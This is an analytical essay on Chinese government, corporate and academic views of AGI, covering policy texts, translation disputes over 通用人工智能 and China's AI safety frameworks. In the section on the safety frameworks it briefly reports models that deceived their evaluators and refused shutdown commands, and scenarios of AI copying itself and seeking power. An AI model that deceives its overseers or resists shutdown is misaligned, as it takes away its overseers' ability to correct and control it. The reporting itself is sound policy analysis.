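# What the Chinese government, AI companies and researchers believe about artificial general intelligence

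## The actors, the Chinese term for AGI, and how beliefs are inferred

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Companies in the United States and China aim to build it, and researchers disagree about how soon anyone will succeed and how dangerous it would be. Chinese officials, companies and researchers do not share one view of it. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that "our destination is AGI" (Chan, 2026, *Does China care about AGI?*). Chan found no direct reference to AGI in the "AI+" policy, which the State Council, China's central government, issued in August 2025 to put AI to work in factories, laboratories and public services through 2035. Senior Chinese professors have signed public warnings about superintelligence.

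In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone who wants to know how seriously China takes AGI to first decide what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China".

### Who decides what

The Chinese Communist Party directs the government, and observers call the two together the party-state. The parts of the party-state have separate jobs. Companies and universities do much of the work on AI.

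| Actor | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Politburo (24 senior Party, government and military officials) | The general direction of policy |
| State Council (the executive branch) | National plans, such as the AI plan of 2017 and AI+ |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Rules for AI services offered to the public |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy, including AI in manufacturing |
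| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, including oversight of data centres and data policy |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | State research programmes |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | China's position in international talks |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and counter-espionage |
| City and provincial governments | Local subsidies, shared computing power and data |
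| State-funded institutes | Their own research, within the remit their funders set |
| Private firms | Which models to train, whom to hire, whether to publish a model |
| University scientists | Their own research; some also advise officials |

A decision usually starts as a brief statement from the central leadership, and lower levels of government add the detail. In April 2023 the Politburo published an account of a meeting at which it urged officials to attach importance to "general artificial intelligence". It had never done so before, according to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. Within weeks Beijing's city government published two documents with specific measures: subsidised computing, pooled training data and funding for research on algorithms. Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* likewise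 describes central policy documents as signals for lower levels to act. Papers from government think tanks carry much less force and are generally nonbinding, though DigiChina's *Lexicon* notes that businesses can take guidance from them.

The ministries also compete. When the 2017 plan appeared, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations thought science ministry officials were using a new office for implementing the plan to win back influence over AI research from other ministries and the national academies. A passage in a plan may therefore reflect one office's interests more than the leadership's beliefs.

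Professors matter in this system because state-run universities and institutes produce a much larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States, while company laboratories produce a smaller share. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives this explanation in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026).

### AGI and the terms around it

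Some definitions of AGI are stricter than others. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two CSET analysts, loosely defined it to Kuo, who writes for *The Diplomat*, as the ability to learn any intellectual task that a human can. Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist at Peking University, requires more. In an interview reported in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), he named three conditions: the system can take on an unlimited range of tasks, notices for itself what needs doing, and decides according to its own values.

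Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some people expect it to follow from AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. If each round were faster than the last, capability would rise very quickly, which is called an intelligence explosion. People who sign warnings about AI worry about loss of control, in which AI acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it.

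These ideas often appear together, but a person can hold one without the others. An engineer may work towards AGI but think an intelligence explosion is impossible because making chips and running experiments takes time. An official may worry about losing control of ordinary software agents without thinking about superintelligence.

Chinese officials often say they want AI to be "controllable" (可控, *kekong*), but they use the word in two ways. In its 2017 plan, the State Council called for AI's development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", which concerns risk. The word also appears in 自主可控, "self-reliant and controllable", a stock phrase for chips and software that no foreign government can cut off. A reader who sees only "controllable" in English can mistake a supply-chain policy for a worry about AI escaping human control.

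### Two readings of 通用人工智能

The Chinese phrase for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two, *tongyong*, mean "general" or "in common use". Because of *tongyong*, the phrase can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many kinds of task rather than only recognising faces or playing Go. Today's chatbots are already general-purpose AI in this sense.

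The history of the phrase supports the first reading. Hannas and Chang told Kuo that the researcher Pei Wang proposed it for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as "AGI" in the early 2000s. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but feared that people would misconstrue the acronym "GAI". Hannas and Chang have gone through thousands of Chinese documents on AI and report that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably and often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

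CSET's own translators, by contrast, chose "general purpose AI" for their English version of Yuan. Their note says that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI, not one that resembles human cognition. That may be right about most writers, but it fits this text badly, because Zhu says in it that general AI must match human ways of thinking and promotes a test for it that he modelled on developmental tests for infants. Another CSET paper drops "AGI" as too ambiguous and looks for any route to broadly capable AI.

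Official definitions do not settle which sense is meant. After the Politburo meeting of 2023, the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained the phrase by contrast with "specialised" AI. Chan takes this as a sign that officials had the weaker sense in mind. However, the passage he quotes also gives "strong AI", a label for the stronger sense, as another name for it, and describes it as having a human-like ability to generalise. The newspaper's example is a fairly modest system that combines text, images and speech and draws on what it knows to solve a new problem, which could fit either sense.

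The meaning of one sentence in the five-year plan of March 2026, 探索通用人工智能发展路径, depends on how the term is translated. If it means AGI, the government wants researchers to "explore development paths for artificial general intelligence", machines that match people. If it means general-purpose AI, the government wants them to look for ways to make AI more versatile, which every AI company does anyway. An English-language forum post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* took the first reading. When a commenter raised the second, the reply was "Certainly changes things." The writer Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's forum, translated the term as "general-purpose AI". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, used "AGI" but warned readers that the Chinese term need not carry the English connotations.

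Context can often show which meaning is intended. Liang used the English letters "AGI", so his meaning is clear. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, defined his term as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities. When a city government uses the phrase to introduce a list of subsidies for data centres and large models, the weaker reading explains every item.

### Did the 2017 plan set a goal of building AGI?

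The dispute over the phrase has centred on the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017. CSET analysts have written that China used this plan to announce its intent to create AGI. Chan counts only one passing mention of the phrase in the plan.

The text, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), sets targets for three dates. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in theory by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council also wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. It named factories, medicine, cities, farming and defence as areas in which to use AI. None of the dated targets mentions general AI.

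The phrase appears in a box listing eight topics for basic research, at the end of the first topic, "big data intelligence". Chan translates the item as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories". The DigiChina translators wrote "common AI", and three items further down they used the same adjective in "common swarm intelligence computing paradigms", where it clearly does not imply an ambition to match the human mind.

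The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the other side. It says the State Council made generalisable intelligence a core research target in 2017, and its evidence is the phrase itself and a call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". The call is weak evidence, because generalisation in machine learning means doing well on cases that were not in the training data, which every useful model has to do. The article also concedes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI, which is hard to reconcile with its own quotation from the plan. Better evidence for this side is a passage where the State Council hopes for learning and reflection that "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", although that passage is about "blended" intelligence, in which people and machines work together.

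CSET also tested the claim of intent against scientific papers that Chinese researchers published between 2018 and 2022. Most dealt with routine applications, but the analysts found a significant body of work on technologies that could lead to AGI. The papers are good evidence that some Chinese scientists were working towards general AI, but they don't show much about what the State Council meant, because scientists pick topics for their own reasons and the plan encouraged them to explore freely.

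The argument that the plan set no goal of building AGI therefore holds even if "AGI" is the right translation, because the State Council listed it as a subject for theoretical research and tied no target to it. The plan's origins also support this argument. Experts from across the bureaucracy drafted it, according to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, and in an early assessment its translators called it "not a moonshot". People abroad reacted more dramatically. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race with China to the plan's publication.

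### Inferring belief from words and actions

Outsiders cannot observe what a minister or a founder expects of AI, so they infer it from speeches, plans, spending, hiring and occasional private remarks, all of which can mislead.

Officials tailor speeches to an audience, so a speech may not show what they believe about AGI. At an international summit on AI safety, Wu Zhaohui, who spoke for China, insisted that every country has an "equal right to develop and use AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) interprets this as an implicit warning against restrictive rules. An official could take this negotiating position whether he thought AGI was five years away or impossible.

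At home, officials repeat what their superiors say. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* describes one case. Xi Jinping said that "new quality productive forces", his term for growth driven by technology, must have a more prominent place in the next five-year plan, and lower-ranking officials then began linking the phrase to the plan. Counting the officials who use a phrase therefore measures how well the hierarchy transmits it, but may reveal little about how many of them believe it.

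Silence is even harder to interpret. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, written by a participant in many dialogues between Chinese and Western experts, describes official Chinese statements as more cautious than the American debate. That caution could reflect disbelief, prudence or secrecy. Costigan thinks Chinese companies, investors and media "know the boundaries", meaning that they can discuss AGI but should not treat it as the country's only goal. If so, they may say less than they think. Chan, however, reasons that a government with a secret AGI programme would probably try to stop founders from using the term so often in public.

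Founders have the opposite incentive, because an ambitious aim attracts investors and recruits. Zhipu and MiniMax, whose heads speak openly of AGI, both went public around the turn of 2026. The term is also used to market more ordinary things. Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners joke that it is "all about bubbles", and a Chinese wiki called "Way to AGI" with more than two million visitors. Among the wiki's hundreds of documents, she found two articles on AGI as a concept, while much of the rest explains how to make money from chatbots. Founders who talk about AGI may be sincere, but they would talk about it in much the same way if they weren't.

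Spending is better evidence of a firm's beliefs than its statements, which are free to make, but subsidies distort that evidence. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management points out in DigiChina's forum that Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese-made chips because public-sector contracts practically required it, and that some data centres using such chips reportedly had their power costs halved. A firm may therefore choose its hardware because of state contracts and subsidies, whatever it expects of AGI. A large data centre isn't clear evidence either, because the same machines can train a frontier model or run software for factories.

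Hiring has a similar weakness as evidence. Tencent recruited Yao Shunyu from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist. This shows that it wants a strong model, but it could want one either to pursue AGI or to build a better assistant inside its apps. Private remarks are probably the least rehearsed evidence, but they reach outsiders through leaks, translations and other people's memories. Even a founder talking to his own staff may be trying to persuade them to stay.

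The actors in the table also overlap, because some people hold several positions at once. Zhu is a dean at Peking University, the founding director of a general-AI institute backed by the city of Beijing and two ministries, and a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body. His view that China should stop copying America's reliance on huge models and pursue "small data" instead is a scientific opinion, but it also describes his institute's work. Jamestown Foundation reports that the investment firm Shanda recruited Dai Jifeng, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, to build an AGI company that would compete with DeepSeek. Qi Xiangdong chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin and sits on the same advisory body as Zhu. AI Safety in China reports that in March 2026 he warned that AI could escape human control and make cyberattacks far easier,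 and called for more use of AI in cyber defence, which is his company's business.

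## The central leadership: AI as an economic tool under human control

China's top leaders treat AI mainly as a way to make the economy more productive. In their view, a country gains from AI when its factories, farms, hospitals and offices use it, so national strength depends more on wide use than on owning the best model. They see China as well placed for this because it has plentiful data, a complete range of industries and a very large market. They see its weak point as advanced chips, which the United States restricts, so they want China to learn to make its own. They also believe AI brings serious risks, which the state must watch for while keeping people in control. This reasoning does not depend on AGI. If AGI did arrive, China would need the same chips, electricity, data and engineers to build or use it.

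Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, said in a 2025 DigiChina forum that the leadership thinks China can win its contest with the United States through AI adoption, without a race to AGI. Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that the Party has celebrated AI as a cure for problems as different as an ageing population, weak consumer spending and climate change. Arcesati doubts that wide use alone will raise productivity, because government agencies and state-owned firms may be too rigid to change how they work.

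The leadership set out its view in five main texts between April 2023 and July 2026. Two of them contain *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. None of the five gives a date for AGI.

### The Politburo in 2023 and 2025

The Politburo made its call to attach importance to general AI at a meeting about the economy. Jiang and Feng reported that this was its quarterly review of economic and social development, held on 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the same sentence of the official account, translated by Heide, the Politburo also called for an "innovation ecosystem" and for attention to "risk prevention".

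That sentence doesn't give any ministry a task, budget or deadline, and it doesn't define general AI. The *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper that explains the Party's economic policy, defined it as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", in Heide's translation. This definition requires more than versatility, but it doesn't require the system to match human abilities.

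Xi Jinping, who leads the Party and the state, returned to AI within two weeks. He wanted China to use it to build a modern industrial system, according to Pan's *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence*. The Party's statement after a meeting he chaired on 30 May instead warned of AI's risks and called for stronger national security measures, according to the Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023).

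The second text comes from a Politburo study session on AI, held on 25 April 2025. The Politburo holds study sessions roughly every six weeks. An outside expert lectures, the members discuss the subject and Xi gives a speech. Only one earlier session, in October 2018, was about AI. The public record of the 2025 session is a summary by the news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

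Xi told the members to "persist in being self-reliant" and to be "strongly oriented toward applications". He wanted China to focus on mastering high-end chips and basic software, and to combine them in a system that foreign governments cannot cut off. He also called for breakthroughs in basic theory so that China could "win superiority" in AI. The leadership therefore cares about advanced research as well as applying existing models.

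Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, told DigiChina that the leadership had never called AI's risks unprecedented before. They also found it unusual for such a high-level document to have a whole paragraph on safety. But Xi did not name any specific dangers, so his warning could cover anything from fraud to humans losing control of AI.

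He told officials to support AI through taxation, government procurement and intellectual property policy, to teach it at every stage of education, and to write laws faster. In Xinhua's account, he gave no agency a particular task and set no deadline.

Xinhua's summary does not mention AGI, but Helen Toner of CSET pointed out in the DigiChina forum that it does not mention large language models, generative AI or agents either. It omits even chatbots, which millions of people were already using and Chinese regulators had already written rules for. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor known for work on computer vision and pattern recognition, not the areas behind the current boom. The missing reference to AGI is therefore weaker evidence of the leadership's views than it first appears.

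### AI+ and its adoption targets

Four months later, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), known as the AI+ policy, set numerical targets for AI use. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It wants China to have fully entered the stage of an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

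The State Council did not explain how to measure penetration, or what the 70 per cent is a share of. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables with AI in them. Depending on how penetration is counted, China could meet much of the target just by people replacing their old phones. Arcesati treats the percentages as aspirations that show local officials and firms where to direct their efforts. She suggests output per worker in each industry as a better measure of success than the number of robots firms install.

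Under the policy, the National Development and Reform Commission must coordinate the work, and every region and ministry must carry it out in a way that suits local conditions. The State Council promises public investment, government purchasing and support for Chinese chips and open-source software, but it sets no total budget and no penalty for missing the targets.

The central leadership expects a great deal from AI, even without AGI. The State Council hopes for "revolutionary leaps" in productive forces and "profound transformations in the relations of production". In Marxist theory, productive forces are the labour, tools and knowledge a society uses to produce things, and relations of production are how people own and organise production. A change in both is about as deep as an economic change can be.

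Some of the policy would also help anyone trying to build AGI. The State Council supports several routes of research at once, new model designs, and very large computing clusters. The policy's section on security covers models whose workings nobody can inspect, false outputs, and biased algorithms, but not loss of control.

### One clause in the five-year plan

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan at the end of its session of 5 to 12 March 2026, Janes reported. The plan sets the government's direction until 2030. Writing for DigiChina's forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the previous plan.

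The sentence that may refer to AGI reads: 鼓励多模态、智能体、具身智能、群体智能等技术创新，探索通用人工智能发展路径。 In the first half, the government encourages new work on agents, embodied AI, groups of AI systems that act together, and AI that handles images and sound as well as text. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* translates the second half as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

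The sentence appears in Part Four of the plan, which is about digital technology. The first chapter of that part, Chapter 12, covers the supply of computing power, algorithms and data. Its second section has five sentences on models and algorithms, of which this is the third. In the first two, the government calls for faster breakthroughs in basic theory and more efficient ways to train models. In the fourth, it calls for general-purpose models and specialised industrial models to develop side by side and improve through use.

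Chapter 13, on AI+, uses the language of a contest and calls for China to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI's industrial applications. The clause on general AI has no such language. Its verb, 探索 ("explore"), is mild, and is also used for a proposal to give schoolchildren spring and autumn holidays. Where the government wants a measurable result, it gives a figure. For example, machines should do more than 80 per cent of ploughing, sowing and harvesting, and about 86 per cent of coastal waters should be of good quality. The clause on general AI has no figure, date, agency or budget. Officials can cite it when they fund research, but they won't have missed a target if the research finds no path to general AI.

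The State Council's 2017 plan for AI used the same Chinese phrase for AGI as the 15th Five-Year Plan, so Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) goes too far in calling the newer plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But a five-year plan covers the whole economy and has more authority than a plan for one technology. The phrase is also more prominent now than in 2017, when it appeared in a list of topics for theoretical research.

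The government also publishes an annual work report listing its tasks for the year, and the March 2026 report does not mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's forum, takes the difference to mean that the government sees general AI as a longer-term goal that is not urgent. Her reading is reasonable, but the work report would look the same if senior officials had little interest in AGI.

Two other parts of the plan may matter as much for advanced AI. The government will study whether to build extremely large computing clusters, which companies need to train the most capable models. It will also push for a system to manage an AI product's risks throughout its life, with safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi asked for these safety measures in April 2025, and the plan makes them part of the government's work until 2030.

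### Human control in Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi's language on risk became stronger in 2026. In January he raised loss of control at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. On 17 July he applied the idea to AI in a keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Arcesati told DigiChina that she knew of no earlier time he had done so.

Xi described AI as a "trusted tool for humanity" in the official English version of his remarks (*Full text*, 2026). He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and later for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also asked "How to get along with thinking machines?", which suggests that he expects AI to be harder to manage than ordinary tools.

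It is less clear what Xi fears. Arcesati told DigiChina that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control or cybersecurity as well as self-reliance. She thinks "loss of control" probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. She isn't convinced that the leadership shares many AI safety researchers' fear that a very capable system could pursue aims its makers never intended. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks hints that it might, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in a model's design.

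Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the same forum that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it briefly alongside other topics, but Xi made it the second of his four main points. She attributes the change to the progress of Chinese companies. In her view, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged far behind, but they can no longer do so now that these models are approaching the best in the world.

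Right after calling for human control, Xi said countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, report this as a complaint about American limits on sharing technology. Xi sees the two demands as compatible. Each government should supervise the AI within its borders, and none should use safety as a reason to deny technology to another. The weakness of this position is that a government that thought some uses of AI too dangerous to permit abroad would have few ways to stop them other than withholding chips, which are among the few parts of advanced AI that governments can count and control.

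Xi's most specific promises were about helping other countries use AI. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, work with six international groupings to set up centres for applying AI, and help 30 countries use an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Xi was less specific about human control. He named no level of capability at which a company must stop, no test that a model must pass and no agency that would decide. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence. He described China's progress in terms of its industries, saying that the core of the "smart economy" was worth at least 1 trillion yuan. The State Council had set the same figure in 2017 as its 2030 target for the core AI industry, although the two categories may not match.

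### Sheehan's account, and what nobody outside can see

*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, on the outlook behind these texts. Sheehan says that Xi sees AI as "an across-the-board enabler of a huge number of industries". He says that Americans ask whether every safety incident and difficult mathematical result means that AGI is close, while China's political leaders evaluate new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". He also says that AI is by far the technology those leaders care about most.

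If a new model proved a famous theorem, someone whose thinking centres on AGI would ask how much sooner AGI might arrive. A leader of the kind Sheehan describes would ask which laboratories and industries could use the model, whether Chinese chips could run it and whether criminals could misuse it. Both might think the result very important and spend heavily in response.

The texts fit this account well. Toner was struck by how little the Politburo's 2025 message differed from earlier ones, though the technology had changed enormously. Xi's warnings grew stronger as AI improved, but they included no forecast of where the improvement would end. However, the texts could look the same if leaders often discussed AGI in private and chose not to publish what they said.

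Xinhua reported that in April 2025 Zheng made suggestions and the Politburo's members discussed them, but it published neither the suggestions nor the discussion. Wagner and Zhou think it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the dangers of the most advanced AI came up.

Official summaries can leave out important remarks. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026), an official account of Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, includes his call to keep AI under human control and his objection to "overstretching" national security, but omits the phrases "trusted tool" and "loss of control". Someone who read only this account would not know that Xi had warned of losing control of AI. Outsiders have only a summary of the 2025 study session, so they can't rule out that someone there mentioned AGI.

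The lack of a date also doesn't prove that the leaders think AGI is far away or impossible. They may keep a forecast private because a wrong one would embarrass them, and predicting that AGI will arrive soon could frighten workers or lead Washington to restrict more chips. Most of their policies don't reveal a forecast either, because they support chips, data and engineers, which are useful with or without AGI.

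Their plans for employment are more informative. If AI could do most intellectual work by the early 2030s, the government would need to prepare for many office workers to lose their jobs. In 2025 the State Council asked officials to assess the risks to employment, but it mainly wanted them to use AI in dangerous jobs and where workers are scarce, and to invest in fields that create new jobs. The five-year plan also calls for using AI to create more jobs. The officials who wrote these policies do not seem to have planned for AGI by 2030, unless they did so in secret.

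## Regulators, state security, Party journals and cities

Other parts of the party-state write about AI in more detail than the top leaders do, and they fear different things. Experts working for the internet regulator have described a future AI that copies itself and competes with people for control. The minister of state security worries mostly about foreign governments and political enemies using AI against the Party. Writers in Party journals disagree about how much to fear a machine without a mind, and city governments want AI industries of their own. These differences largely reflect each body's responsibilities.

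### Loss of control in three safety frameworks

Chinese regulators first described AI escaping human control in the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The framework lists AI's risks and gives advice on reducing them. National Technical Committee 260, which drafts China's cybersecurity standards, publishes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China and has issued a new version each September since. In the table below, the wording of the first two versions comes from The Straits Times, and the rest comes from a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*.

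| Version | On loss of control | Wider focus |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control | Risks inside AI systems and risks from their use |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence, then gain resources, copy itself and seek power; a new principle calls for "preventing loss of control" | Adds effects on jobs and ethics |
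| 3.0 (September 2026) | Discusses models that deceived their evaluators and refused commands to shut down | Adds separate entries for AI agents and for embodied AI |

The framework's 2024 version said only that nobody could rule out such a future. The 2025 version described it as starting with a leap in intelligence larger than anyone expected. This resembles an intelligence explosion, but The Straits Times reports no mention of AI systems improving themselves. The text may refer to a leap with another cause, such as a training run that works far better than planned. An expert wrote on the regulator's website that the new principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development.

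By 2026 the drafters could cite real cases. Besides the models that resisted shutdown, the cases in version 3.0 include social networks built for AI agents, according to OhmyNews. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, attributes the new focus to what agents can do. He says people used to feed data from the real world into computers, but now an agent's online computations have effects in the physical world.

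An appendix to version 3.0 sets out how to manage an agent from start to finish. The operator gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person must approve any high-risk operation. When retiring an agent, the operator cancels its credentials and stops any remaining processes. OhmyNews compares this to hiring, supervising and dismissing an employee, and concludes that China now regards agents as actors rather than tools. That conclusion goes too far, because security engineers take much the same precautions with ordinary software that has access to a company's systems.

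The framework also covers many dangers unrelated to loss of control. Version 3.0 lists content that threatens the official ideology, "cognitive warfare", the loss of cultural diversity and the limits that carbon targets place on AI. It classes foreign export controls that cut off supplies as an inherent safety risk of AI. Its criteria for trustworthy AI include a right not to be forced to take sides. Committee 260 organised 26 research institutes, universities and companies to write the document, which may help to explain its breadth. The framework is good evidence that Chinese experts take loss of control seriously enough to include it, but weaker evidence of how they rank it against the other risks.

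*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of AI "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a system that stops following its rules or its users' wishes and one that people can no longer steer or manage. A shopping agent that orders the wrong goods is out of control only in the first sense, because its owner can still switch it off. The AI described in the 2024 framework, which copies itself and competes for power, is out of control in both senses.

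### Which rules bind companies

No part of the framework is binding on its own. Committee 260 issued the first version to "promote consensus and coordinated efforts", according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European standards office in China. The official notice of version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), states a similar purpose. The notice does not mention loss of control, but it lists "strengthening risk awareness and ensuring safety and controllability" as a guiding principle, which repeats one of the four headings of Xi's July speech almost word for word.

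A warning in the framework can become a legal obligation in stages. According to OhmyNews, the framework shapes national standards, the standards shape rules for each industry, and companies put those rules into practice. A company has a legal duty only once a regulator writes the warning into a regulation or a mandatory standard. China has published a standard on identities for AI agents, GB/Z 185-2026, but the "GB/Z" marks it as technical guidance, which is voluntary.

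Officials admit that much of the testing does not exist yet. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a technical centre under the Cyberspace Administration, said that regular professional testing was urgently needed for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. His remarks appear in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CNR. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write the framework, described a system combining companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. None of the tests they listed would show whether a model can copy itself or seeks power.

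Regulators have gone into more detail on agents. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued guidelines that call on developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines leave the final say over an agent's decisions with its user. They list "operational loss of control" as a risk, along with data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. Loss of control here is meant in the everyday sense of an agent misbehaving at work. Such guidelines tell companies what regulators expect but don't have the force of a regulation.

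The binding rules mostly govern the content AI services provide to the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or harms national unity, along with pornography and discrimination. A company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so they do little to regulate the stage that worries many AI safety researchers, when a company trains and tests a powerful model in its own laboratory.

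The regulators' history helps explain this emphasis. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a pair of commentaries by Arcesati and Creemers from April 2024, describes a regulatory programme that began in 2021 with companies' recommendation algorithms and later grew to cover chatbots. Arcesati notes that one aim of the detailed technical standards is to stop chatbots from giving politically undesirable answers. Creemers, who teaches modern Chinese studies at Leiden University, writes that the leadership has worried about influences on public opinion since at least 1989. He thinks the government puts managing threats to the regime first and expects companies to do much of that work as a normal part of doing business.

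This could change. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. The framework is also useful in diplomacy. When reporters asked about warnings from American AI researchers, a foreign ministry spokesperson cited version 3.0, released the day before, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

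### The minister of state security

On 13 September 2026, the day before version 3.0 came out, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published a long article on AI's dangers in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration. The article's title calls for a "security barrier" around AI. A Chinese-language newspaper in the United States called it Beijing's most detailed and highest-level account of AI's security risks so far (World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*). It may be the most detailed, but Xi, who outranks Chen, had spoken about AI's risks two months earlier.

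Long extracts appear in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). Chen lists six threats:

- **Political security.** Hostile forces can use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated fake accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply.
- **Cyberattacks.** AI finds weaknesses in software and links them into an attack, so attackers need less skill and money.
- **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect Chinese data, and careless users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
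- **Technological monopoly.** Certain countries, which he does not name, use sanctions lists, export controls and closed models to hold others back.
- **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms can amplify prejudice, automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility, and the law often lags behind.
- **War.** AI helps armies to gather intelligence, identify targets and make decisions.

In most of the six, people or governments use AI against China. None is about an AI that pursues aims of its own. Even when Chen discusses agents, he worries about who might control them, warning that popular open-source ones, which Chinese users nickname "lobsters", could let an outsider take over a user's device.

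It is unsurprising that Chen puts political security first, because his ministry runs China's intelligence services and secret police (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He also has a practical reason. He writes that AI products had more than 500 million users in China by June 2026, so a false story generated by AI could reach a very large audience.

Chen does take the most advanced models seriously. He names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new phase in which AI automates both attack and defence. Their capabilities alarmed him, though Martin points out that he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

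Chen's remedies would mean more AI development in China. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, he wants a platform for supervising AI security, earlier warning of risks and regular safety guides for companies and government departments. He also wants new national and local pools of data and faster research on the principles of AI, on chips and on the software that developers use to build models. These proposals make sense if the threat is American models, because China would then need to match them and do without them. Someone who feared that any sufficiently capable AI might escape control would have less reason to want faster research.

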